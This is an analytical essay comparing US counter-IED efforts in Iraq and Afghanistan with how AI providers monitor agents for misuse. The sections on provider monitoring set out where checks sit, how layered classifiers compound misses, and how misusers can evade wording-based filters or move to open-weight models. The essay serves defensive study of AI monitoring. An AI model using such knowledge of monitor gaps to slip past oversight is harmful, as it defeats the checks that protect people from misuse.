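# Counter-IED defence as a model for monitoring AI agents against misuse

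## The two problems and the terms needed to compare them

An improvised explosive device, or IED, is a home-made bomb, often placed on or beside a road. IEDs were the leading cause of death among American troops in Iraq and Afghanistan, and the armies fighting there built a layered defence called counter-IED. They used jammers and armour against the devices, searched the roads and pursued the people behind the attacks, while the bomb makers changed their designs in response.

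An AI agent is a language model that carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as a browser or a command line. Some people try to use agents to commit fraud or break into computers, and they too change their approach when a safeguard stops them. The companies that provide agents also defend in layers, with automatic checks on each conversation, monitors that link accounts, and investigators who ban whole operations. Can a defence against bombs whose designs kept changing guide the monitoring of AI agents?

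### The weapon and its toll

NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Countering Improvised Explosive Devices* (2018) defines an IED as a device placed or made in an improvised way, normally from non-military parts, to destroy, incapacitate, harass or distract. The definition does not limit what an IED can look like. In *The Enduring IED Problem*, Tranchemontagne (2016) counts this variety among the weapon's attractions, because it makes countermeasures hard to develop. He also lists low cost and low risk to the bomber. Tranchemontagne, a retired US Navy bomb disposal officer, dislikes the phrase "weapon of choice" because many groups use IEDs only when they cannot get anything better. If he is right, a campaign to stop insurgents using IEDs depended partly on what other weapons they could get.

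IEDs caused roughly half of American deaths in Iraq and Afghanistan, though counts differ. In *How the IED Won* (2017), Jason Shell, who served in both countries as a Navy bomb disposal officer, attributes to IEDs about 60% of the deaths in Iraq and half of those in Afghanistan, more than 3,500 in all. He attributes the same shares of the wounded to them, more than 30,000 people. Nicholas Dockery, an Army special forces officer, gives a lower count in the Modern War Institute's *Getting Artificial Intelligence Procurement Right*: 2,640 deaths, or 48% of those with a known cause.

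Shell argues that IEDs are powerful because they can be planted in advance and left to go off later. The bomber can be far away by then, so troops who find a bomb have nobody to fight. At best, removing it puts them back where they were before it was planted.

### Three lines of operation

US doctrine divided the work into three lines of operation. "Defeat the device" meant finding and clearing bombs, and protecting troops from any that were missed. "Attack the network" meant targeting the people who financed, built and placed the bombs, through raids, detentions and control over materials. JIEDDO, the Pentagon's counter-IED organisation, also listed surveillance, biometrics and the forensic study of recovered devices among the means it supplied for this work. A fingerprint or a distinctive way of assembling bombs could link several of them to one person. "Train the force" meant preparing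 troops to operate where bombs were common.

NATO uses the same three lines, with "prepare the force" in place of "train the force", and depicts them as pillars on a foundation of understanding and intelligence. Its doctrine treats the explosion as one event in a longer "IED system", in which people raise money, recruit, build the device, watch the target, place the device and afterwards study how the troops reacted. The defender can intervene in any of these activities. NATO notes that work close to the point of attack has an immediate effect that may not last, whereas work further back, on finance for example, takes longer to show results but has a longer-lasting effect. The doctrine also describes the contest as "competitive learning", which the side that adapts faster will win, and acknowledges that even a successful effort cannot always defeat the IED system decisively.

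### JIEDDO's goal and the missing outcomes

The Pentagon set up the Joint IED Defeat Organization (JIEDDO) in 2006 to lead and coordinate its efforts to defeat IEDs "as weapons of strategic influence". Thomas Metz, a former director whom Shell quotes, described the aim as raising the cost and risk of using IEDs until the enemy "would move on to something else". The goal was therefore to change the attacker's choices, not to remove every bomb, and one could in principle check whether it had been met.

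The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, judged that JIEDDO had not done so. GAO's *Warfighter Support* (2012) examined the planning behind JIEDDO, which had received over $18 billion by the end of fiscal year 2011. The auditors distinguished output measures, which record activity, from outcome measures, which compare a programme's results with its purpose. JIEDDO had output measures, such as the percentage of its initiatives that a military service adopted, but that percentage could rise every year without any change in the number of people killed by bombs.

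JIEDDO's 2007 plan had no way of measuring outcomes. Its 2009–2010 plan had performance measures, but JIEDDO dropped them because it decided they were irrelevant to its goals. GAO identified 17 planning actions or triggering events between 2006 and 2011, each of which had either lapsed or fallen short of good practice. GAO partly blamed the Defense Department, which had never translated the general mission into goals that could be used to evaluate JIEDDO or the military services.

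JIEDDO's new plan, the *Counter-IED Strategic Plan 2012*, came out in January 2012 with 230 metrics that the auditors had no time to assess. Its five goals are to identify requirements, provide intelligence and analysis, acquire solutions, lead training and build a community of partners. All five are tasks for JIEDDO rather than changes in what bombers do. In the foreword, which Time quoted, JIEDDO's director wrote that the threat and its networks "are here to stay".

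The Defense Department later drew up six lasting counter-IED capabilities and eighteen supporting tasks, and GAO closed its recommendation on outcome goals as implemented. That decision looks generous, since one of the six, the ability to identify threat networks, is a capability rather than an outcome. GAO had also recommended that the department assess JIEDDO's own plan for outcome goals and measures of effectiveness, but it closed that recommendation as not implemented after Congress reorganised JIEDDO.

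Counter-IED outcomes are hard to measure, as GAO conceded in an earlier report that Inside Defense covered. In an example from NATO's doctrine, a fall in the number of bombs found may mean that there are fewer bombs or that fewer patrols are looking for them. An AI company's published count of banned accounts is ambiguous in the same way, because it rises when misuse rises and also when the company looks harder. Shell proposes three questions that are closer to JIEDDO's purpose: whether the insurgents' advantage in cost and risk shrank, whether IED casualties fell faster than casualties overall, and how far the bombs forced changes in US strategy. The first question needs hardly any rewording to apply to AI misuse.

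### How a provider serves an agent, and where it can check

The model behind an agent usually runs on the servers of the company that provides it. A customer's software sends the model a request containing the task, the conversation so far and a list of available tools. The model sometimes returns an answer, but often it returns a tool call, which is a structured instruction to do something such as open a web page or run a command. A program around the model carries out the call, frequently on the customer's own computer, and sends the result back in the next request. This loop can repeat hundreds of times in one task.

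The provider therefore handles every request and every output, even when the actions take place on a machine it cannot inspect. It has four natural places for a monitor, meaning a system that reads the agent's traffic and flags or blocks what looks harmful:

- **The request.** A classifier, a model that sorts content into allowed and disallowed, can read it before the agent does anything. It sees what the customer asks for, which may be one innocent-looking piece of a larger task.
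- **The output.** A check here can stop a tool call before the surrounding program executes it. Every such check adds cost and delay, and an agent produces a great many outputs.
- **The account.** The provider can look across weeks of sessions and notice a pattern that no single session contains, provided it has kept the records. Privacy commitments to customers may limit how long it keeps them.
- **The group of accounts.** Shared payment details or a common way of working can show that several accounts belong to one campaign, a set of sessions or accounts that serve a single operation. At this level human investigators usually have to judge the evidence.

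Checks on requests and outputs resemble "defeat the device", and work on groups of accounts resembles "attack the network". "Train the force" corresponds more loosely to safety fine-tuning, the additional training that teaches a model to refuse harmful tasks. The comparison is limited because soldiers patrolled roads that other people also used and partly controlled, while an AI provider owns its service and can cut off a customer's access.

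A provider controls only its own systems, though. Anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its internal parameters, and run it on private hardware where none of the four checks exists. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To defend against malicious AI* (2025) describes an ecosystem of such models with no gating mechanisms and no practical way to stop a determined actor. It proposes defensive AI that works alongside other agents, detects misuse and flags anomalies, and compares this defence to an immune system.

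Misuse here means that a person uses an AI system to cause harm. Harmful behaviour that the system initiates is a separate problem, even if the same monitor might catch both. A provider's usage rules do not settle individual cases, because the same request can be legitimate or criminal. A security tester hired to probe a company's network and a thief who wants to rob that company may ask an agent for the same scan. The tester has permission, but the provider usually cannot verify that from the text. Soldiers faced a similar problem when they saw someone digging near a road, because the person could be a farmer or someone burying a bomb.

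### Terms for detection

Six terms recur in both fields, and each has an example from either side.

| Term | Meaning | On a road | In an AI service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature-based detection | Looking for features already known from earlier attacks | A searcher recognises a type of device that troops recovered last month | A classifier matches a request to the wording of a known fraud scheme |
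| Anomaly-based detection | Looking for departures from what is normal, without knowing the attack in advance | A patrol halts because a busy market street is empty at noon | An account that wrote advertising copy for months starts scanning networks overnight |
| Recall | The share of real attacks that a detector flags | Of all the bombs on a route, the share that the team spots | Of all the fraud sessions, the share that the monitor flags |
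| False-positive rate | The share of harmless cases that a detector flags | Of all the harmless rubbish heaps, the share that the team stops to examine | Of all the ordinary coding sessions, the share that the monitor flags |
| Base rate | How common real attacks are among everything the detector examines | The share of suspicious-looking spots that hide a bomb | The share of all sessions that involve misuse |
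| Precision | The share of alarms that are real attacks | Of all the stops, the share at which there is a bomb | Of all the flagged sessions, the share that involve misuse |

People easily confuse precision with the false-positive rate. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that trigger an alarm, while precision is the share of alarms that are correct, so the same detector can do well on one measure and poorly on the other. Precision also depends on the base rate. When a search team moves from a heavily mined route to a quiet one, a larger share of its stops may be false alarms even if the team is just as skilled as before.

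Armies usually reported the find-and-clear rate instead of recall. This is the share of placed IEDs that troops found and removed before they exploded. It is close to recall but leaves out bombs that neither exploded nor were found. AI providers have a larger gap of this kind because people notice an explosion, but a successful fraud may never be traced to the agent that helped with it.

Signatures may still catch a new attack if the defender has recorded enough of them, because an attacker who changes one part of an intrusion tends to reuse the others. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011) make this argument in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, a Lockheed Martin paper. In their illustration, an intruder changes the packaging and delivery of an attack between December and March but repeats the method of breaking in, and the defence still works. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence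 into Weapon Systems* (2019) holds that only anomaly detection can catch an attack with no known signature, but this is correct only for an attack that is new in every part.

### Earlier comparisons

No author appears to have compared counter-IED work with the monitoring of AI agents, so this report draws on separate records of each. Several writers have come close. Dockery uses JIEDDO as a warning about how the Pentagon buys AI, but the concern there is contracts and oversight. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Le and colleagues, 2025) compares safety fine-tuning to the cat-and-mouse game between attackers and defenders in computer security, but doesn't mention bombs.

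The closest military precedent concerns drones. In *Ghosts of the Road* (War on the Rocks, 2025), the Navy officers Andrew Tenbusch and Trevor Phillips-Levine ask whether the three counter-IED pillars suit this newer threat. They would keep "prepare the force" and "defeat the device" but drop "attack the network", because drone parts come from a vast commercial supply chain, mostly in China, and because drones don't depend on scarce bomb makers whose capture would weaken the network. Their method of judging each pillar separately is a good one to borrow, since part of a framework can fail while the rest still applies.

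Hutchins and colleagues link IED defence to computer security. They cite a model of IED attacks as a chain of stages, from funding to execution, as a forerunner of their own "kill chain", which divides an intrusion into seven phases, from reconnaissance to the final theft or damage. The attacker has to complete every phase, so a defender can stop the intrusion by blocking any one of them. The idea caught on, and in *Cybersecurity in practice*, Muller (2024) critically examines how it now shapes the field's daily work and its understanding of what a threat is.

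The two traditions drew opposite lessons from the chain. Hutchins and colleagues conclude that persistent intruders have no inherent advantage, because they must reuse tools to keep their costs down, and defenders can recognise what is repeated. Shell, after a decade of roadside bombing and efforts to counter it, concludes that the bomb builder keeps the initiative in a long fight. Cost explains part of the disagreement, because an attacker who can afford to change everything each time leaves defenders little to recognise.

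## Radio jammers and armoured vehicles in Iraq

American radio jammers in Iraq worked against only one kind of trigger, and bomb makers could change a device's trigger without changing much else. Armour, however, protected a crew from the blast whatever the trigger.

### The first jammers

IEDs became the leading cause of American combat deaths in Iraq within months of the invasion. Smith (2011), a brigadier in the Australian Army, writes in *Improvised Explosive Devices in Iraq, 2003-09* that the first reported American death from an IED after major combat ended was in June 2003, and that by August and September IEDs were killing more Americans in combat than gunfire, rockets and mortars together. Carr (2011), in *Defeating the IED*, counts 22 IED incidents in June 2003, more than 600 a month a year later and more than 2,000 a month by June 2006. In October 2003 General John Abizaid, who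 commanded US forces in the region, asked for a "Manhattan-like project" against the bombs. The Army started with a twelve-person task force, whose commander thought it could mitigate the threat within six months.

Many of the early bombs were radio-controlled, which let the bomber choose the moment of detonation from a distance. A jammer on a vehicle transmits on the same frequencies and drowns out the bomber's signal. British forces had used the technique in Northern Ireland for almost 20 years, and the US Navy had owned a few such systems since the 1990s. The first Army jammers, called Warlock, reached Iraq before the end of 2003. They were part of a Pentagon programme called CREW (Counter Radio-Controlled IED Electronic Warfare).

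Supply was slow at first. *Army Snaps Up Jammers* (2005) reports that in December 2004 the Army added $42 million to a Warlock budget of $4.7 million, and that in March 2005 General Richard Cody announced the purchase of more than 8,000 jammers. Cody warned that they were "no silver bullet", but said they had contributed to a 40% drop in IED casualties. *The Secret History of Iraq's Invisible War* (Shachtman, 2011) reports that the Pentagon eventually bought more than 50,000 jammers for over $17 billion, or roughly $340,000 each.

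The jammers also interfered with each other. The Marines chose a type that transmitted constantly, while the Army chose one that waited until it detected a suspicious signal. According to Carr, a Marine officer who had worked on counter-IED operations in Iraq, when vehicles carrying the two types drove side by side, the Marine jammer repeatedly set off the Army one until the Army one overheated. The jammers disrupted troops' own radios too. According to Pentagon records quoted in Vanden Brook (2007), *Bomb jamming also zaps radio signals*, jammers could "cause the loss of all communications" for American troops nearby.

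### The move to other triggers

The jammers' basic weakness was public knowledge before the big purchases. RANE's *The Pros and Cons of IED Electronic Countermeasures* (2004) explains that a jammer does nothing against a bomb connected to its operator by wire, because there is no radio signal to jam. The same is true of suicide bombs and of victim-operated bombs, which a passing person or vehicle sets off. Insurgents in Iraq were already using wired bombs and suicide bombs in 2004, so when the jammers spread, the insurgents could use more of these without having to invent anything.

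The jammers seem to have worked against radio-controlled bombs. The share of American casualties caused by these bombs fell over the 18 months from mid-2006 to late 2007. Smith calls the decline significant but gives no percentage, and he notes that there is little open data on such secret equipment. Shachtman goes further and credits the jammers with taking away the insurgents' most potent weapon.

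However, the falling share is weaker evidence than it seems, because it would fall if jammers stopped radio-controlled bombs from exploding, but also if bombers gave up radio and killed as many people by other means. Casualty totals suggest that a good deal of this switching took place. The Wilson Quarterly's *Calming the IED Storm*, a summary of Shachtman's article, puts American IED casualties at more than 7,700 by May 2005 and about double that by the end of 2006. There were therefore about as many casualties in those twenty months or so, while jammers were spreading, as in the whole war before them. Salon (2007) reported that IEDs caused just over 20% of American deaths in the first two years of the war and about 50% in the year before January 2007.

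None of this proves that the jammers failed, because attacks were increasing steeply and might have killed far more people without them. But it does make Cody's 40% figure a poor guide to what followed.

AFCEA, a professional association for military communications and electronics, reported that car bombs and suicide bombs supplanted bombs placed in or beside the road as countermeasures improved. The alternatives to radio-controlled bombs have drawbacks for the attacker. A wire can be followed to the bomb, and the Pentagon paid for airborne sensors designed to spot wires on the desert floor. A victim-operated bomb goes off under whoever arrives first, who may be a local farmer. A suicide attack uses up a recruit. Jammers probably made bombing more awkward even where they didn't make it rarer, but nobody seems to have measured by how much.

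The Army then needed a different countermeasure for each new trigger. It revived the mine roller, a Second World War device that a truck pushes ahead of itself, to counter pressure triggers. For another class of trigger, soldiers improvised a decoy that set the bomb off early, and JIEDDO refined it into a product called Rhino. Carr thinks the bomb makers had the advantage because they built each device on the spot and could alter it faster than a laboratory could develop a response. The history of the jammers supports his view, since the second generation of CREW equipment entered service in Iraq in April 2008, nearly five years after the first bombs.

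### Armour

American forces went into Iraq with few armoured vehicles other than combat vehicles. Most troops and supplies travelled in trucks and Humvees, the military's general-purpose vehicle, and most Humvees had no armour. Soldiers bolted on scrap metal, which they called hillbilly armour. Official armour kits began to arrive in November 2003, and by July 2005 the Army had met a request for 9,727 factory-armoured Humvees.

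Even armoured Humvees gave too little protection, partly because a more lethal bomb designed to penetrate armour had appeared. In June 2005 commanders asked for 1,169 better vehicles. The result was the MRAP (mine-resistant, ambush-protected), a heavy truck with a V-shaped hull that deflects a blast from below before it can break into the crew's compartment. South African engineers had perfected the shape more than 20 years earlier. The Pentagon's inspector general later found that the department had known about the threat and the vehicles for years before 2003 but had bought none for this kind of war.

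The MRAP programme started only in November 2006, 17 months after the request. It then moved quickly because Robert Gates, the new defence secretary, made it the Pentagon's top purchasing priority in 2007. Orders passed 25,000, and by January 2010 the Pentagon had delivered 15,000 vehicles to Iraq and Afghanistan at a cost of over $22 billion. The delay therefore had little to do with technology. Smith attributes the acceleration largely to Gates, an outsider with no stake in the earlier approach. Carr blames the delay on the armed services' reluctance to buy vehicles they might not want in a later war.

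### Attacks per casualty

Shell measures the combined effect of armour and jammers by the number of IED attacks it took to cause one casualty. In Iraq that number rose from five to 20, which he credits to both defences together. The figure does not show which of them did more.

Total casualties also depend on the number of attacks, so they did not necessarily fall by three-quarters. As an illustration, if every incident in Carr's figures had been an attack, the 600 incidents of June 2004 would have caused 120 casualties at the old rate, and the 2,000 incidents of June 2006 would have caused 100 at the new rate. The increase in attacks would have offset most of the fourfold improvement in protection. Casualties in Iraq dropped sharply only after attacks became rarer, from June 2007, and both Shell and Carr attribute that mainly to the turn against the insurgency.

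In Afghanistan, the number of attacks needed to cause a casualty fell from 14 to 11 through 2010, so the same number of attacks caused about 27% more casualties. The Congressional Research Service's *Improvised Explosive Devices (IEDs) in Iraq and Afghanistan* (2008) had already noted that effective attacks were rising there while attacks in Iraq were declining.

Both defences worked poorly in Afghanistan. Many bombs there had no electronics, so there was nothing to jam. Carr adds that the heavy vehicles from Iraq could not handle the terrain, and the Pentagon had to order a lighter MRAP that could drive off-road. In the Center for Public Integrity's *JIEDDO the Manhattan Project that bombed*, Todd Bowers, a Marine who served in Afghanistan in 2009, says his unit's jammers were usually broken. When his convoy reached a suspicious stretch of road, two Marines got out and walked ahead with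 hand-held detectors while he sat in what he called a "quarter-million-dollar" vehicle.

The strategy also required soldiers to patrol on foot, where a V-shaped hull could not protect them. The troops who arrived in the Afghan surge had orders to protect the population and win its confidence, which they could hardly do from inside a truck. Shell links these foot patrols to the jump in total IED casualties after 2010, but not to the earlier fall from 14 to 11. The terrain and simpler bombs better explain that fall, although foot patrols may have contributed too.

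### The $265 bomb and the $525,000 vehicle

Shell's case that the bombers won relies heavily on cost. A $265 device could disable a $525,000 armoured vehicle, which cost nearly 2,000 times as much. If we apply his casualty figures to vehicles, so that disabling one took five bombs at first and 20 later, the attacker's cost rises from $1,325 to $5,300. The vehicle still costs about 99 times as much. The defenders would have had to make the bombers use almost 2,000 bombs per vehicle to equalise the costs.

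The price of the device excludes what insurgents paid people to plant it. Montgomery Meigs, then JIEDDO's director, said in the U.S. Army's *Organization Makes Progress Defeating IEDs* that an unemployed young man could easily collect $300 for putting out a bomb and filming it, so labour may have cost more than the bomb. Including labour raises the cost of 20 bombs to $11,300, and the vehicle still costs 46 times as much. At the 2006 rate of 2,000 incidents a month, devices and planters together would have cost the insurgents around $14 million a year. JIEDDO's budget for fiscal year 2006 was $3.5 billion. Bomb makers, safe houses and finance would add to the insurgents' costs, but the total would have to be about 250 times as large to match JIEDDO's budget.

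The arithmetic is sound as far as it goes, and it explains why better protection never persuaded insurgents to give up IEDs. Shell adds that the devices got cheaper during the wars while armour and jammers got more expensive. But the comparison treats the vehicle as what the army was trying to save. If a bomb wrecks a truck and the crew walks away, the armour has done what the army bought it to do. A dollar also meant far less to the Pentagon than to an insurgent cell. The ratio shows which side could afford to keep fighting longer, but it is little help in judging whether the armour was worth buying.

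### Money per life saved

Two economists, Rohlfs and Sullivan, studied that question in *The Cost-Effectiveness of Armored Tactical Wheeled Vehicles for Overseas US Army Operations* (2013), using restricted military data to follow what happened to Army units as their vehicles changed. They sorted the vehicles into light, medium and heavy, with MRAPs in the heavy group. Their earlier presentation, *The Cost-Effectiveness of the Army's Medium and Heavy Tactical Wheeled Vehicles* (2010), puts the switch from light to medium between late 2005 and early 2008, and the switch from medium to heavy between late 2007 and the end of 2008.

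Medium armour saved lives in infantry units at an estimated cost of $1.1 million to $24.6 million per life. The economists' preferred estimates fall below $7.5 million, their threshold for what is worth spending to prevent one death. Inside Defense's *MRAP Money* quotes a simpler estimate, that every seven medium vehicles saved one life, at $1 million to $2 million per life. Medium armour made no difference to deaths in administrative and support units, presumably because they met fewer bombs. Heavy vehicles saved no more lives than medium ones, although they cost about $600,000 apiece, roughly three times as much.

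The Army spent about $35 billion on heavy vehicles. At $7.5 million per life, the vehicles would have to save about 4,700 lives to justify that cost, more than the roughly 3,500 Americans that Shell counts as killed by IEDs in both wars. This is a harsh test, because it ignores injuries and the 3,500 excludes deaths that armour prevented. Still, it shows how much the heavy vehicles had to achieve beyond what medium armour already did.

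The MRAP programme office disputed the data behind this finding, and in *The MRAP*, a 2012 magazine article, the president of the vehicle maker Oshkosh Defense answered that a soldier's life was "priceless". That is a fair sentiment but a poor guide to purchasing, since money spent on one vehicle cannot buy protection for someone else. Rohlfs and Sullivan, in turn, criticised the Pentagon's evidence for counting everyone inside an MRAP during an attack as a life saved, as if they would all have died in an armoured Humvee.

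Gayl (2013) raised a more serious challenge in *Incomplete Rohlfs–Sullivan Analysis of the Cost-Effectiveness of Armored Tactical Wheeled Vehicles*. He objected that the study did not appear to consider what killed each soldier, whether a vehicle was involved or how well the different vehicle types survived a blast. He preferred to measure deaths per insurgent attack. Rohlfs and Sullivan replied that this measure is misleading because new vehicles change when, where and how attacks happen, which is why they had counted all the casualties in a unit.

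Their reply also applies to Shell's five-to-20 figure, which is the same type of measure as Gayl's. If insurgents respond to MRAPs by hastily laying many ineffective bombs, attacks per casualty will rise even though no soldier is safer. If they leave the MRAPs alone and bomb foot patrols instead, comparing vehicles will overstate the MRAP's benefit, and only a count of the whole unit's losses will show the problem.

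The economists' method has its own weakness, which is that heavy vehicles replaced medium ones just as the violence in Iraq was subsiding. Breaking Defense (2012) reports that they attribute the fall in deaths in units that received MRAPs to the calmer conditions, not the vehicles. That may well be right, but with fewer deaths left to prevent, a real advantage from heavier vehicles would have been hard to detect. The case for medium armour in infantry units is fairly strong, but the case that heavy armour added nothing is weaker, and we can infer little from it about how MRAPs would have performed in the worst months of 2006.

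Shell's and the economists' claims are compatible. The bombers could spend far less than the forces they attacked while medium armour was still worth buying for the lives it saved. Judging an AI monitor by comparing its cost with the attacker's spending would likewise leave out the harm it prevents.

### One class of design or many

A jammer is a design-specific defence because it interferes with one way of setting off a bomb, while armour is largely design-independent because it reduces the harm after any kind of trigger has worked. In a hypothetical case where 60 of every 100 bombs are radio-controlled and jammers stop 90% of those, the jammers stop 54 bombs. If the bombers then move to other triggers until only ten in 100 bombs use radio, the jammers stop nine, even though they still stop 90% of radio-controlled bombs. Armour that halves the harm from an average blast still halves it after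 the switch.

The army still needed the jammers after bombers went back to wires, because the bombers could return to radio as easily as they had left it. Radio-controlled bombs stay rare only while jamming makes them useless. A defence against one design can therefore become a permanent expense with few visible results.

Armour also has limits. Bombers built devices to penetrate it, and Commander John Moulton of the US Navy argued in *Rethinking IED Strategies* (2009) that troops could not "out-armor or out-engineer the problem", although they could reduce its effects. Crews also had to put up with the vehicles' bulk on every journey, including the great majority without an attack.

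An AI provider faces a similar choice. A filter trained on the wording of one fraud scheme resembles a jammer, since a fraudster may get past it by describing the scheme differently. A daily cap on the emails an agent can send is more like armour. It limits the damage from any email fraud run through that account, however the fraudster words the request, but it also inconveniences a charity with a long mailing list. The cap gives no protection once the fraudster moves the work to an open-weight model on a private computer, much as an MRAP gave none to the Marines who got out to walk ahead of it.

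## Route clearance and the search for what looks out of place

Route clearance is the systematic search of a road by a specialist unit so that others can use it. The two Marines who walked ahead of their convoy with hand-held detectors were doing this on a small scale. Armour helped a crew whose vehicle had already reached a bomb, but a clearance team had to find the bomb first, often with no better clue than a patch of road that looked different from the day before.

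### Working through a road

Armies had far more road than their clearance teams could search, so commanders had to choose which routes to search and leave the rest unsearched. They considered which routes the next convoys needed and where bombs had turned up before. In SOFREP's *Dismount Considerations During Route Clearance Operations*, a practitioner bases the plan on the same history, including the types of bomb troops have found in the area and the types of attack they have faced.

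US doctrine for clearing mines put a sweep element at the centre of the team, where engineers did the searching. Armed troops protected the sweep element and looked for mines off the road, and a support group included medics and mortars. A deliberate sweep of a full-width military road took at least two squads of engineers to cover its width.

Drones or other aircraft could fly the route before the vehicles set out, so the crews had a list of places to approach with care. An aerial camera covers a long stretch quickly but shows less detail, so the vehicles still had to drive the stretches where it had found nothing.

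Route clearance crews drove slowly and searched the road and its edges by eye, with rollers or ground-penetrating radar to check the surface. *Tracker Mindset for Explosive Device Emplacement Indicator Detection* (Schweitzer and Davison, 2014), an Army Research Laboratory study, reports that soldiers find most IEDs with unaided vision and that the Army's expensive sensors had not changed this. *ARL-led studies underway to improve IED visual detection* (Gibson) makes the same point. An observer must look at a spot for two to three seconds to recognise what is there, and a truck at ten kilometres an hour covers about seven metres in that time. Attention also drops steeply after the first half hour, except in people so practised that the task has become automatic.

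Where the vehicles did not fit or gave too poor a view, or where earlier finds gave reason for caution, soldiers got out and searched on foot. Searching on foot became more common with the move from Iraq to Afghanistan, and JIEDDO's *Train the Force* describes a rapid purchase of hand-held detectors so that units could practise with them before deploying. Schweitzer and Davison, however, began their study after noticing that operators of one Army model listened so intently to its tones that they overlooked visible traces of digging, and even the mine.

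When someone suspected a spot, the team could back off and send a robot to examine it. This was slow, but by then only a few square metres needed checking. If the robot confirmed a bomb, disposal specialists dealt with it, or engineers with the right certificate destroyed it where it lay. The Army journal Engineer describes a 2009 order requiring clearance engineers in Afghanistan to take extra training for this, at Kandahar or Bagram. Destroying a bomb on the spot reopened the road sooner but left less forensic evidence that could identify its maker.

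Insurgents could mine the road again within hours, so the team had to repeat the search before the next convoy unless somebody had watched the road continuously since the clearance, from the air or from a post.

Each step leaves the next one less to examine. Suppose aerial images and the crews' own observation pick out 100 places along a road, a closer look from the vehicles cuts these to 30, soldiers on foot cut them to five, and the robot finds that one of the five is a bomb. The team could not have sent a robot to all 100 places. But the misses at each step add up. If the crews notice 80% of the bombs, the foot searchers keep 90% of those on the list and the robot confirms 95% of what remains, the team removes 68% of the bombs. A perfect robot would raise that only to 72%, because it never reaches the bombs that the earlier steps missed. Similarly, if an AI provider runs a cheap classifier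 on every request and a more expensive one only on the requests the first flags, the second cannot catch misuse that the first missed.

### What the find-and-clear rate measures

Shell puts the find-and-clear rate in both wars at 40% in the earliest months and 60% by the end of 2011, which means the share of recorded bombs that exploded fell from 60% to 40%. Shell considers this change far too small to make insurgents think of giving up the weapon.

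Other figures show less improvement, or none. In October 2010 Lieutenant General Michael Oates, then JIEDDO's director, said that the detection rate in both wars had "hung at about 50 percent" since 2004 (Pellerin, 2010, *General Sees Progress in Counter-IED Fight*). The Pentagon had spent nearly $9.5 billion on detection since fiscal year 2006. According to DVIDS, the US military's news service, troops in Afghanistan found and cleared 55% of the bombs in June 2011, which had more IEDs than any earlier month.

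*Insurgent Learning* (Trebbi, Weese and colleagues, 2018), the largest study, found no progress in clearing bombs. It analysed 94,679 declassified records of IED events in Afghanistan between 2006 and 2014. Its linear models show no significant trend in the share of bombs that troops cleared. Its logit models, which are designed for yes-or-no outcomes, show a worsening trend, equivalent to a rise in the chance of an explosion from about 37% to 40%. Trebbi and colleagues argue that the insurgents kept pace with the coalition. For instance, when the coalition issued metal detectors in large numbers, the Taliban made bombs with less metal, and JIEDDO had to send radar.

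These accounts are closer than they look. Shell starts in the first months of each war, before the data of Trebbi and colleagues begin, so an early improvement followed by a long plateau near 50% would fit both of them and Oates as well. A temporary peak around 2011 would barely change a straight line fitted to nine years of data. From 2010, Afghan forces, who had less equipment, took over more and more of the fighting, which could have lowered the national average even if coalition teams were improving. A steady climb from 40% to 60%, the natural reading of Shell's two figures, has the least support.

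The find-and-clear rate also depends on whether weapons caches are counted. The Afghan records contain 36,681 explosions, 43,420 bombs that troops neutralised and 14,578 discoveries of weapons caches. Without the caches, the rate for the whole period is 54%. If each cache counts as a bomb that troops found in time, the rate is 61%. That seven-point difference comes only from the method of counting, and it is about a third of the improvement that Shell reports.

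The rate leaves out bombs that neither exploded nor were found. *Pentagon Report Shows Huge Jump in IED Attacks in Afghanistan* (2010), a Military.com article, quotes JIEDDO's own warning that there may have been a "significant number" of these. Trebbi and colleagues have to assume that the pattern of missing bombs stayed the same for nine years.

The rate can also improve while explosions increase. Barbero (2012), who succeeded Oates, told the Senate that IED events in Afghanistan rose from 9,300 in 2009 to 16,800 in 2011. Even if the rate had risen from 40% to 60% entirely within those two years, explosions would have increased from 5,580 to 6,720. Raw counts of finds are an even worse guide. Lopez (2011), in *JIEDDO working to reverse trend for larger IEDs in Afghanistan*, reports that the number of bombs found and cleared had doubled while attacks were at "historic highs". With more bombs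 in the ground, troops would have found more of them without any gain in skill.

JIEDDO sometimes preferred to measure the share of attacks that were effective. Oates said that this share had dropped from 25% to 16% between August and January (Pellerin 2011, *Effective Bomb Attacks Decline in Afghanistan*). But Trebbi and colleagues found that IEDs became less effective every winter, probably because the most skilled bomb makers left for Pakistan, so some of the drop would have happened anyway.

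Barbero made a larger claim in 2012, when he said that steady improvement in finding bombs had helped to cut American casualties by more than 40% in a year, according to the U.S. Army's *Congress told IEDs will remain 'weapon of choice' for decades*. Shell offers another explanation, which is that Afghan forces took the lead in 2012 and IED attacks on them rose by 124% that year. Better searching may have contributed to the fall in American casualties, but much of the danger had shifted to Afghan forces.

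The rate also does not show who found the bomb, which might be a clearance team, an infantry patrol or a farmer who phoned in a tip. Common Dreams (2010) reported that Afghans turned in only 2.6% of the bombs in the first half of 2010, and 1% in June. Some counterinsurgency specialists treated tips as a sign of local trust in the troops, and by that measure trust was collapsing. Cuomo and Gorman (2010), in *CSIS's Afghanistan IED Metrics Report Does Not Tell the Whole Story*, objected that they had seen the opposite as Marine company commanders in Helmand. Their district may have been unusual, but a national average cannot show whether it was. Some tips were also paid for, and DVIDS reports nearly $800,000 in rewards for about 700 tips on bombs and caches over 11 months, or a little over $1,100 each.

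The rate also leaves out stops for harmless objects. A team that examined every heap of rubbish might find more bombs and would certainly keep the road closed for longer, but its rate would reflect only the finds.

### Comparing the same ground over time

Much of the search was for anomalies. One way to automate this is change detection, which compares two images of the same ground taken at different times. Software aligns the images, corrects as far as it can for light and camera angle, and marks whatever differs. An analyst then decides which differences to check on the ground.

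But roads change constantly for harmless reasons. Wind moves rubbish, rain reshapes the surface, and people dig ditches. More of these changes build up when the gap between two images is long, but shortening the gap requires more flights.

Heat sensors have a related problem with false positives, since soil, plants and litter warm and cool at different rates. The Service to America Medals honoured Joshua Fairley and his team at the Army Corps of Engineers for their work on these errors. They used a Defense Department supercomputer to simulate terrain, including soil moisture, weather and rubbish, so they could identify which heat patterns belonged to the natural background.

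Analysts use wide-area aerial surveillance to look for anomalies in movement. An aircraft circles over a town for hours and records all of it. After an explosion, analysts can run the recording backwards to see who stopped at the spot and where they came from, which helps them pursue the network behind the bomb. Catching the bomber in the act is much harder, because nobody yet knows which of the thousands of movements matters.

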